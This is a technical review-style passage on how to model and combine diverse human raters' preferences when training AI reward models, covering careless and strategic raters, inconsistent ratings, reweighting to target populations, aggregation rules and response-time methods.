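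Pay has the same effect as a rubric with a very large weight. Raters who earn more or keep their jobs by matching reference labels have an incentive to guess those labels, whatever they think of the responses.

Vague instructions cause a different problem. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT guidelines, which told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". He points out that a rater can't tell whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own. Some raters will probably apply each of the three. The types in a mixture could then reflect differences in how raters understand their job, just as they could reflect different readings of "helpful".

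Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and choosing the raters' role for each. For an ideal-point model, this could mean using rubrics and reference labels for correctness, which nearly everyone values, and asking raters which response they themselves prefer in length or tone. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed personal preferences of this kind, asking about 15,000 people in five countries to choose their favourite of four responses to everyday prompts, with no reference answers to match. Their choices varied widely within every country, but the distribution had a single peak near the middle rather than two separate groups.

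Dropping the rubric doesn't have to make the answers worse. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare outputs and 4.7 minutes to apply a rubric, and the comparisons better recovered quality differences that the researchers had planted. A company that wants to keep its rubric could measure the rubric's pull, $\lambda$, by withholding the rubric from a random half of the raters. If the two types are 2 apart without the rubric and 0.5 apart with it, $\lambda$ is about three-quarters.

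### Careless answers

Suppose a share $e$ of raters pick at random without reading the responses. If everyone answered carefully, the share choosing the less detailed response of a pair with midpoint $m$ would be $F(m)$, the proportion of ideal points below $m$. The company instead observes

$$(1-e)\,F(m) + \frac{e}{2}$$

With $e$ at 20%, this share never falls below 10% or rises above 90%. Even when both responses are far longer than anyone wants, 10% of raters pick the longer one. If the company has only anonymous single answers, the noiseless ideal-point model can explain this only by placing 10% of raters beyond that end of the scale. It does the same at the other end. In the running example, it would find four groups instead of two:

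| Position on the scale of detail | True share of careful raters | Estimated share of all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below every true ideal point | 0% | 10% |
| Around 0 | 60% | 48% |
| Around 2 | 40% | 32% |
| Above every true ideal point | 0% | 10% |

Inattentive raters therefore look like raters with extreme preferences. A model that assumes a single bell curve can't represent them separately, so it widens the whole curve by an amount that depends on which pairs the company used. If careful raters' ideal points have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula from the precinct model gives a standard deviation of 0.84 from bisectors at 0 and 2, but 1.56 from bisectors at −1 and 3. Comparing very different responses doesn't help, because a rater who doesn't read them still picks at random.

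Raters with truly extreme preferences would produce the same shares of answers as an equal number of random raters. Linking each rater's answers can distinguish the two groups, because a rater who wants more detail than any response offers will choose the longer response in every pair, while a random rater will choose it only half the time.

Showing the same pair twice is a more direct test. Raters who pick at random contradict themselves on half of the repeats. If 20% of raters always pick at random and the rest are always consistent, 10% of all repeats disagree, all from that fifth of the raters. If instead every rater guesses on 20% of the questions, 18% of repeats disagree, spread across all raters. The company should drop the careless raters in the first case, but in the second it probably needs shorter sessions or better pay.

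To check each rater's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of their items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, until each rater has 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With 20 repeats, someone who picks at random matches 15 or more of their earlier answers only 2% of the time, while someone who is 90% consistent matches fewer than 15 only 1% of the time. But most participants in PRISM gave too few answers for this test.

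Developers can also add a type to the mixture for raters who answer at random, choosing each option with a probability of one-half. The rater in the earlier example of expectation-maximization chose B over A, B over C and C over A. If 20% of raters answer at random and the others split 60 to 40 between ideal points at 0 and 2, the chance that this rater was guessing is 23%. More answers from the same rater would show whether they were guessing.

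However, some careless raters are perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the response on the left passes the repeat test unless the company swaps the two responses the second time. A rater who always picks the longer response, to save reading, passes even if they are swapped, and the model treats this shortcut as an ideal point at the far end of the scale. Raters who use such shortcuts can also do well on ordinary measures of accuracy. By one estimate in *JudgmentBench*, about two-thirds of the experts' success above chance in preferring the better output was associated with its length.

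*Users as Annotators* proposes a check that needs no repeats. Users see responses from two models, one known to perform better, and preferring the better model's responses counts as a sign of care. This works if the models differ mainly in correctness. If they also differ in style, a careful user with unusual tastes looks careless, and the check removes or discounts the smaller type of rater, as the screening test did.

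### Preferences that are weak or absent

A rater may also read carefully and have no preference to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, and he called these answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later described a milder case, in which people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both are common in the data companies use to train AI systems, especially on questions of value.

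Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people use their own values and judgment to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They report that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is doubtful, because an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold gives 43,933 pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%.

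They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
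| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 63 and 85 for a response that agreed with a political opinion |

We can't tell from these 44 cases how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for differing by at least 15 points. The sorting was also partly circular. They put the greetings under "no preference" because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting.

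PluriHarms treats three pairs of prompts as equivalent in all but wording, yet in 16.7% of cases a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the reworded version. But the average rating was also 15 points higher for the first wording, so many raters may have seen a real difference between the two.

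In the paper's appendix, which simulates panels of five people, using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Using only the less consistent half reversed it for 11 prompts. The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to be the sum of both results.

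The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings too permissive. But the gap may instead come from how they measure consistency. They count people as inconsistent if their ratings vary nearly as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across random prompts. Li and colleagues chose prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so someone who judges each request on its details will vary their ratings within a theme much more than someone who objects to the whole theme.

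All these results concern ratings of single items, not pairwise choices. If a rater is in a generous mood and scores every response 30 points higher, the ratings become inconsistent but the order of the responses doesn't change. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than answering the survey questions Converse studied, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

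They also respond to the objection that a richer noise model could account for the inconsistencies. They argue that someone with no preference needs different treatment from someone whose preference depends on the wording, and that the errors tend to go in one direction. They answer the objection that raters were merely inattentive by pointing out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering raters produces a better reward model.

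Other researchers read the same kind of disagreement as genuine. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models systematically mispredict the preferences of raters in the minority even when they predict the majority's well. Li and colleagues also treat disagreement in PluriHarms as a signal, and they found that raters' demographic and psychological traits predict part of it. Those traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits. Both stable differences that the traits don't capture and passing moods could explain much of the rest.

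To fit a mixture, we need to know whether the variation lies between people or within them. Suppose all raters are alike, and each time they answer they have a 60% chance of wanting the bare answer and a 40% chance of wanting everything. If each rater answers once, the answers split just as they would if 60% of raters always wanted the bare answer and 40% always wanted everything. If the company asks everyone about A and C twice, raters with fixed preferences give the same answer both times, while the wavering raters do so only 52% of the time.

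But the second question has to come on another day, because a rater may still have the same thing in mind a minute later. All the answers from one sitting would then agree with each other, and a mixture fitted to them would find two camps that don't exist. The model by Shen and colleagues draws a new type for every comparison, so it would make the opposite error and miss firm camps.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to surveys greatly changes the distribution of answers. A company that gives raters this option should keep those answers, because dropping everyone who is undecided will make the population look more divided than it is.

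### Strategic answers

Raters with firm preferences may still misreport them to influence the AI system. Suppose a company estimates each rater's ideal level of detail and trains its system to aim for the mean. Five raters have ideal points at 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the mean is 0.8. If one of the raters at 2 answers as if their ideal point were 6, the mean rises to 1.6. If they answer as if it were 8, the mean rises to 2, which is exactly what they want. The raters at 0 then have a reason to exaggerate in the other direction.

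The median of the five ideal points is 0, and a single rater at 2 can't change it by answering differently. With other ideal points, one rater can sometimes move the median, but only further from that rater's ideal point. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's 1980 work on when rules of this kind reward only honesty.

Several features of the ideal-point approach limit exaggeration. If no bisector lies above 2, raters at 2 and 6 give the same answers, so a rater at 2 can't exaggerate by answering as if at 6. PAL can't place a rater outside the range of its prototypes, although enough exaggerating raters could move a prototype. If the company uses the model to personalize responses, exaggerating hurts the rater, because someone who answers as if at 6 gets the long responses that a person at 6 would want.

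Raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying when a single Bradley–Terry score is fitted to everyone's comparisons. If everyone compares every pair, the score ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Say three raters rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. B wins nine comparisons, A wins eight and C wins four. If two of the raters who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B falls to seven wins and A comes first. In an election between only B and C, the same lie could only have helped C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists possible defences, including rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count and models that represent differences between raters explicitly.

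Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse the problem for raters with linear weights. In one of their examples, the first rater values only one feature, say detail, and the second only another, say warmth. Response $a$ has ½ of each feature, and response $b$ has ¾ of detail and no warmth. The company picks the response with the higher total value to the two raters, which is $a$, with 1 against ¾ for $b$. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the apparent total for $a$ falls to ½ and the company picks $b$. The first rater gains ¼ and the second loses ½. The MaxMin method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which favours the least satisfied group, can also reward lying. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

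Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, a method that never rewards lying can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a theorem about voting rules, which implies that such a method must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed options.

They get a better result by assuming that the company can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature and allows for errors in estimating those weights. The gain from lying then shrinks towards zero as each rater answers more questions, as long as the questions vary all the features. With $d$ features and $n$ answers from each rater, the loss in average satisfaction is at most of the order of

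$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For ten features, ignoring constants, reducing each term of the bound to 0.1 takes 1,000 raters who each give a billion answers. The true loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound guarantees little to a company whose raters each answer a few dozen questions.

Raters' incentives also depend on how the system uses their reports. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties whose reports shape an AI system over many rounds of selecting its outputs, and proves that neither party can gain by lying.

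The concern about strategic raters is theoretical so far. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer no data on real ones. Paid raters seldom know how the company will combine their answers, and they may never use the system. Public leaderboards that rank AI models by people's votes are a more likely target, since developers gain from a high rank, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies how people could manipulate them. A strategic rater would be hard to detect in a fitted mixture, because their answers are as consistent as those of a sincere person with an extreme ideal point. A company could compare a rater's answers with the responses the same person chooses for their own use. Some researchers have designed payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical.

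Even when every rater is sincere, whoever assigns the items can steer the result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past ratings to predict who would judge which items harshly, then chose who rated what without changing how many items each person rated or how many raters each item had. In one test on recorded safety ratings of chatbot conversations, 104 people rated three items each. A model trained on the steered ratings flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past ratings. With a different split of the same data, the rate rose only from 0% to 5%.

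Such steering violates the condition that the pairs a rater sees must not depend on what the rater wants. A mixture that includes raters' identifiers and past answers could correct for some of it, because it estimates how each person tends to judge each kind of item, whereas the model in this experiment learned only from each item's average rating. Assigning questions at random is simpler. In a second test, on ratings of hazards in road videos, making just some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings narrowed the gap between models steered towards high and low scores.

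## Whose preferences does the mixture describe, and how can they be combined?

Even a mixture that describes a company's raters perfectly may misdescribe the people who will use the AI system, because the raters are whoever the company could hire, and some of them answer far more questions than others. An electorate, by contrast, is the group of people whose preferences should count, and each of them has one vote. Even if the company knows how its users are divided, it still has to decide which response to give them.

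### Counting people and counting answers

Suppose a company has 100 raters. On the scale of detail, 60 have ideal points at 0 and want the bare answer, while 40 have ideal points at 2 and want everything. The raters at 0 make 10 comparisons each and the raters at 2 make 30 each, so the company has 600 comparisons from the first group and 1,200 from the second. In the pooled data, response A beats B in only 33% of comparisons, though 60% of the raters prefer A. A Bradley–Terry model would rank the responses C, B, A instead of A, B, C.

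Some mixtures also make the mistake of giving more weight to raters who answer more. Expectation-maximization for rater types estimates each type's share by averaging over raters, so the estimates would still be 60% and 40%. But it fits each type's ideal point to individual answers, so the type's busiest raters have the most influence on where that point lies. PAL, the mixed-membership model by Chen and colleagues, draws its training batches from the pool of comparisons, so a rater with 30 answers has about three times as much influence on its shared map and prototypes as a rater with 10. A model that draws a new type for every comparison weights raters by their number of answers when estimating both the shares and the ideal points.

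The simplest remedy is to divide the weight of each answer by the number of answers its rater gave, so that every rater has a total weight of one. This makes the estimates noisier, because a person who answered once now counts as much as a person who answered a hundred times. Reweighting also makes little difference unless the raters who answered most have different preferences from the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues averaged their 44 cases of inconsistent ratings by person instead of by case, every category's average changed by less than one point on the 100-point scale. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of fairness judgements about pairs of sentences, collected new labels to control each person's influence, because people in an earlier dataset had given unequal numbers of labels.

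### Reweighting to a target population

Giving each rater one vote doesn't make the result representative if the mix of raters differs from the population. Survey researchers correct for this with post-stratification. They divide people into groups, such as age bands, and weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to training data. If one of two groups makes up half of the population but a third of the raters, its weight is 1.5 and the other group's is 0.75. Because the first weight is twice the second, every answer from the underrepresented group is included twice.

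For a mixture, the company can estimate each type's share within each group of raters, then weight the groups by their shares of the company's users. Suppose three-quarters of the raters are under 40, and 70% of them have ideal points at 0, compared with 30% of the older raters. Across the whole pool, 60% of raters have ideal points at 0. If half of the company's users are under 40, the correct figure is 50%. With this weighting, 1,000 raters are only about as informative as 750 raters whose ages already match the users'.

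Eckman and colleagues tested their method on simulated judgements of 3,000 tweets. Half of the population was more inclined than the other half to call a tweet offensive, but the rater pool contained too few of these people. A model trained on the pool's answers predicted the wrong probabilities, and the error was larger when the two groups differed more. Duplicating the underrepresented group's answers reduced the error to about the same level as training on a representative pool. The model's score for yes-or-no predictions was about the same whichever pool it was trained on, so a company that checks only those predictions could miss the problem. For hate speech, which is rarer, the method helped only on tweets that divided the raters.

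The simulation was favourable to the method, because group membership was the only cause of disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's group. As Eckman and colleagues acknowledge, a company needs reliable figures for the population and truthful information from its raters, and the weights reduce bias only if the characteristics they are based on are related to the answers. Those characteristics may not be related to how people rate AI responses. Demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in various scenarios, and different demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait, such as a particular social inclination, at similar rates.

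Weighting by age or country would have changed little there, but that doesn't show the raters were representative. People who take rating jobs may have more patience for long texts than others of the same age and country. A company could correct for this by asking a random sample of its users a few of the questions it asked its raters, and weighting the raters to match the users' answers.

No weighting can represent people whose views are missing from the rater pool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users whose preferences lie outside the span of its prototypes, however many questions they answer. PAL's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new users come from the same population as the raters. A skewed pool also skews PAL's starting guess for new users, which is the average of the existing raters.

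### The best single response

Suppose now that the company has the right population and wants one response for everyone. If a response at $x$ gives a person with ideal point $a$ a loss of $\|x-a\|^2$, the best response on average is the one with the lowest average loss. Let $\bar a$ be the mean ideal point and write

$$x-a = (x-\bar a) + (\bar a-a)$$

Squaring gives three terms. The cross term, $2(x-\bar a)\cdot(\bar a-a)$, averages to zero over the population, because the deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

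$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-a\|^2 = \|x-\bar a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2$$

The last term is the variance of the ideal points. It is the same for every response, so the best response is the one nearest to the mean. The company doesn't need to know anything else about the population, including whether people form one group or two.

In the running example, with 60% of people at 0 and 40% at 2, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.96:

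| Response | Position | Squared distance from the mean | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1.44 | 2.4 |

B is the best response on average, although it is nobody's favourite and the pooled choices rank A first.

The company does have to estimate the mean well, and the three pairs in the example aren't enough. From them it can learn that 60% of people are below 0.5 and 40% are above 1.5, but not how far below or above. If the two camps were at −1 and 2, the mean would be 0.2 and A would be best. If they were at 0 and 4, the mean would be 1.6 and C would be best. These populations give the same answers to the three pairs, so the company would need pairs with bisectors further out.

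Averaging losses also assumes that a unit of squared distance matters equally to everyone. A would be best if each unit mattered more than twice as much to the people at 0 as to the people at 2, and C would be best if it mattered more than 4.5 times as much to the people at 2 as to the people at 0. A fitted model can't supply these weights, because a rater whose choices follow the distances closely may care more or may just read more carefully. Asking for scores from 0 to 100 doesn't supply them either, because raters use such a scale differently. *PEBS* adds that a reward fitted to the pooled scores describes an average rater who matches no individual.

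Many voting theorists avoid comparing people's utilities, but Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that without such comparisons, no voting procedure can meet a short list of fairness and efficiency conditions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite a 1977 paper in which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that averaging becomes possible once utilities are comparable. We assume this comparability when we add up distances in the ideal-point model.

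### What a pooled reward computes

Training a single reward model combines raters' preferences by a particular rule, even though developers don't usually choose one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, or how often each response wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally common, and a model that can give each response any score. In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 40%.

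The Borda count differs from average utility because it uses only each person's ranking. For someone at 0, the losses from A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, so B is nearly as good as A and far better than C. But B is only in the middle of that person's ranking, as it is for someone at 2, so the Borda count gives B no credit for being acceptable to everyone.

The count also depends on which other responses are available. Suppose the company adds two even longer responses, at 2.5 and 2.6. Everyone prefers C to both of them, so C now wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60% and B wins 55%. C has moved from last place to first, although no one's preferences have changed and the average losses from A, B and C are the same as before.

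Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the pooled ranking does match average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. A population with two camps breaks this condition because everyone loses the same amount from B but either 0 or 4 from A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. An ideal-point model avoids this result only by assuming how utility falls with distance from the ideal point.

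Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the company's feedback teaches the assistant to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers lose one unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it adds 3.2 units per customer on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Reweighting the customers to match all students would not help if low-income students were still a minority, because the comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses. The paper adds that giving more weight to strong preferences can also be dangerous, if it means catering to the people with the most extreme ones.

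The problem with majority voting is different. It can produce cycles. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under general preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. Average loss can't produce a cycle, because it gives each response a single number.

### Aims that need more than the mean

A company may have other aims than the best average, and most of them require it to know more about the population.

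| Aim | Choice in the example | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | B | The mean ideal point |
| Low average loss, equally shared | B | The mean and how much losses vary between people |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off | B | The most extreme ideal points |
| Two responses for people to choose from | A and C | Where the camps are and how large they are |
| Chances in proportion to support | A 60%, C 40% | How many people rank each response first |
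| A personal response | A or C | Each user's own ideal point |

Ge and colleagues work out which moments are needed for several of these aims when raters have linear weights. Maximizing average utility requires only the first moment (the average weights), which can be identified from one answer per rater. To account for inequality, they subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. This requires the second moment, and so two linked answers per rater. According to their bounds, halving the error takes four times as many raters for average utility, but sixteen times as many once the standard deviation is included. With ideal points, the standard deviation depends on moments up to the fourth, because utility is based on squared distance.

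Another way to discourage inequality is to maximise Nash welfare, the average logarithm of people's utilities, which falls steeply if anyone's utility is very low. A few moments can approximate it closely, as Ge and colleagues show, but no finite number determines it exactly. If the highest utility is at most nine times the lowest, the error is at most 0.17 with two moments and 0.025 with four. The logarithm requires positive utilities, but utility in an ideal-point model is minus a squared distance, which is never positive. A company would have to add a constant to everyone's utility, and its choice could change the result.

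On a line, the response that minimises the worst-off person's loss lies halfway between the two most extreme ideal points, regardless of how the rest of the population is distributed. If 90% of people were at 0 and 10% at 2, the mean would be 0.2 and A would have the lowest average loss, but B would still be best for the worst-off. Depending only on the extremes makes this aim very sensitive to errors. A single person at 10 would move the target from 1 to 5, and careless raters can look like people with extreme preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin method is less sensitive because it optimises for the least satisfied type instead of the least satisfied person, but its result depends on how many types the company chose to fit.

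Siththaranjan and colleagues tried something similar without types. Their model gives each response a distribution of utilities, and they scored responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution. They trained it on Anthropic's data, which mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, and tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI system into answering harmfully. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher score in 25% of cases, and the cautious scoring reduced this to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points. In this test, the cautious scoring helped with a neglected criterion rather than a neglected group of people.

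If the company can offer several responses, it can aim for a set in which everyone finds something they like. In the example, offering A and C reduces the average loss from 1.0 to zero, and B, the best single response, isn't in the best pair. The mean and variance don't determine how well this works, because offering A and C would leave an average loss of 0.4 if the ideal points followed a single bell curve with the same mean and variance. Ge and colleagues prove that enough moments can identify a nearly optimal set, but in ten dimensions, with utilities of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, their theorem requires 200 moments. For this aim, fitting a mixture makes more sense than estimating moments.

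Alternatively, the system could choose responses at random, in proportion to their support. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider a near-tie in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system trained only to maximise a pooled reward always gives the first, and a shift of two percentage points would make it always give the second. The same happens with Nash learning, which looks for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no alternative beats by a majority. Kim and colleagues want the system to give each response with a probability of at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first.

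Pairwise choice shares can't determine those first-choice shares without further assumptions. The three 60–40 splits in the example also fit a population in which only 20% rank A first, unless the company uses the responses' positions to rule it out. Kim and colleagues don't use positions, so they work with all the first-choice shares that fit the data.

However, proportional chances can produce a higher average loss than a compromise. Giving A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time produces an average loss of 1.92, nearly twice the loss from always giving B. Kim and colleagues count only first choices, so they give no weight to a compromise that everyone finds acceptable but nobody ranks first.

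With personal rewards, the company doesn't have to combine preferences. The most that personalisation can gain over a single response placed exactly at the mean is the variance in the identity above, which is 0.96 in the example. To personalise, the company needs each user's own ideal point, and the distribution serves only as a starting guess.

It also matters whether a split in preferences lies between people or within one person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) discusses an example from Dumoulin and colleagues with two datasets. In one, a single rater likes both short and long texts but not medium ones. In the other, one rater likes short texts and a second likes long ones. A medium-length text might be a fair compromise between the two raters, but it would be the worst choice for the single rater. Personalisation does not help when many people receive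 the same text, or when a response affects people other than the user.

### Response times as a measure of intensity

For any aim that adds up people's losses, a company would like to know how strongly each rater prefers a response. Echenique and colleagues propose measuring this by how quickly the rater answers. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A rater's evidence wanders at random but drifts towards the better response, at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in utility. The rater answers when the evidence reaches a threshold, $b$ for one response or $-b$ for the other. Without the times, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of choosing the better response is

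$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}$$

The choice between A and B has a threshold of 1. The people at 0 prefer A by one unit of squared distance, and the people at 2 prefer B by three.

| Ideal point | Share of people | Preference for A | Chance of choosing A | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 40% | −3 | 0.2% | 0.33 |

A wins 53% of the choices, but the average preference is −0.6, which favours B. Decision times provide the information missing from the choices, since the people at 2 decide more than twice as fast as the people at 0.

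Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average to the population's mean preference, however preferences are distributed. They estimate the threshold from the fastest answers. The method needs only one answer from each rater, who can stay anonymous, and it recovers an average that can't be recovered from choices alone.

In simulations, the error of the method that uses response times kept falling as the data grew, while the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at the wrong answer. The gain was much smaller on real data, which consisted of 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Both methods estimated how people on average weigh money against delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate's cosine similarity to the average of the individual estimates was 0.998 with response times and about 0.994 without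 them.

The method assumes that all raters have the same threshold. If thresholds differed, a hasty rater would look like one with strong preferences, so the method replaces the assumption that people's utilities are comparable with the assumption that they are equally cautious. Raters also have to read the responses, which takes much longer than choosing between two sums of money. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems but did not test the method on AI responses.

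In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried using raters' response times to learn their preferences between AI responses in MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters. Because some people are faster than others, they compared times only within each rater's own answers, and trained a reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the rater had chosen quickly. This performed poorly. They suspect that the raters' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the time they took to decide. Even if the method had worked, comparing times within one rater would have shown only which of that person's preferences were stronger, not whether one person cared more than another.

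Agreement between raters was a more useful signal. When Kaufmann and colleagues treated pairs on which all four raters agreed as strong preferences, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by three percentage points. But agreement measures how strong a preference is only if people want broadly the same thing. In a population with two camps, a 60–40 split would count as a weak preference even if everyone felt strongly.
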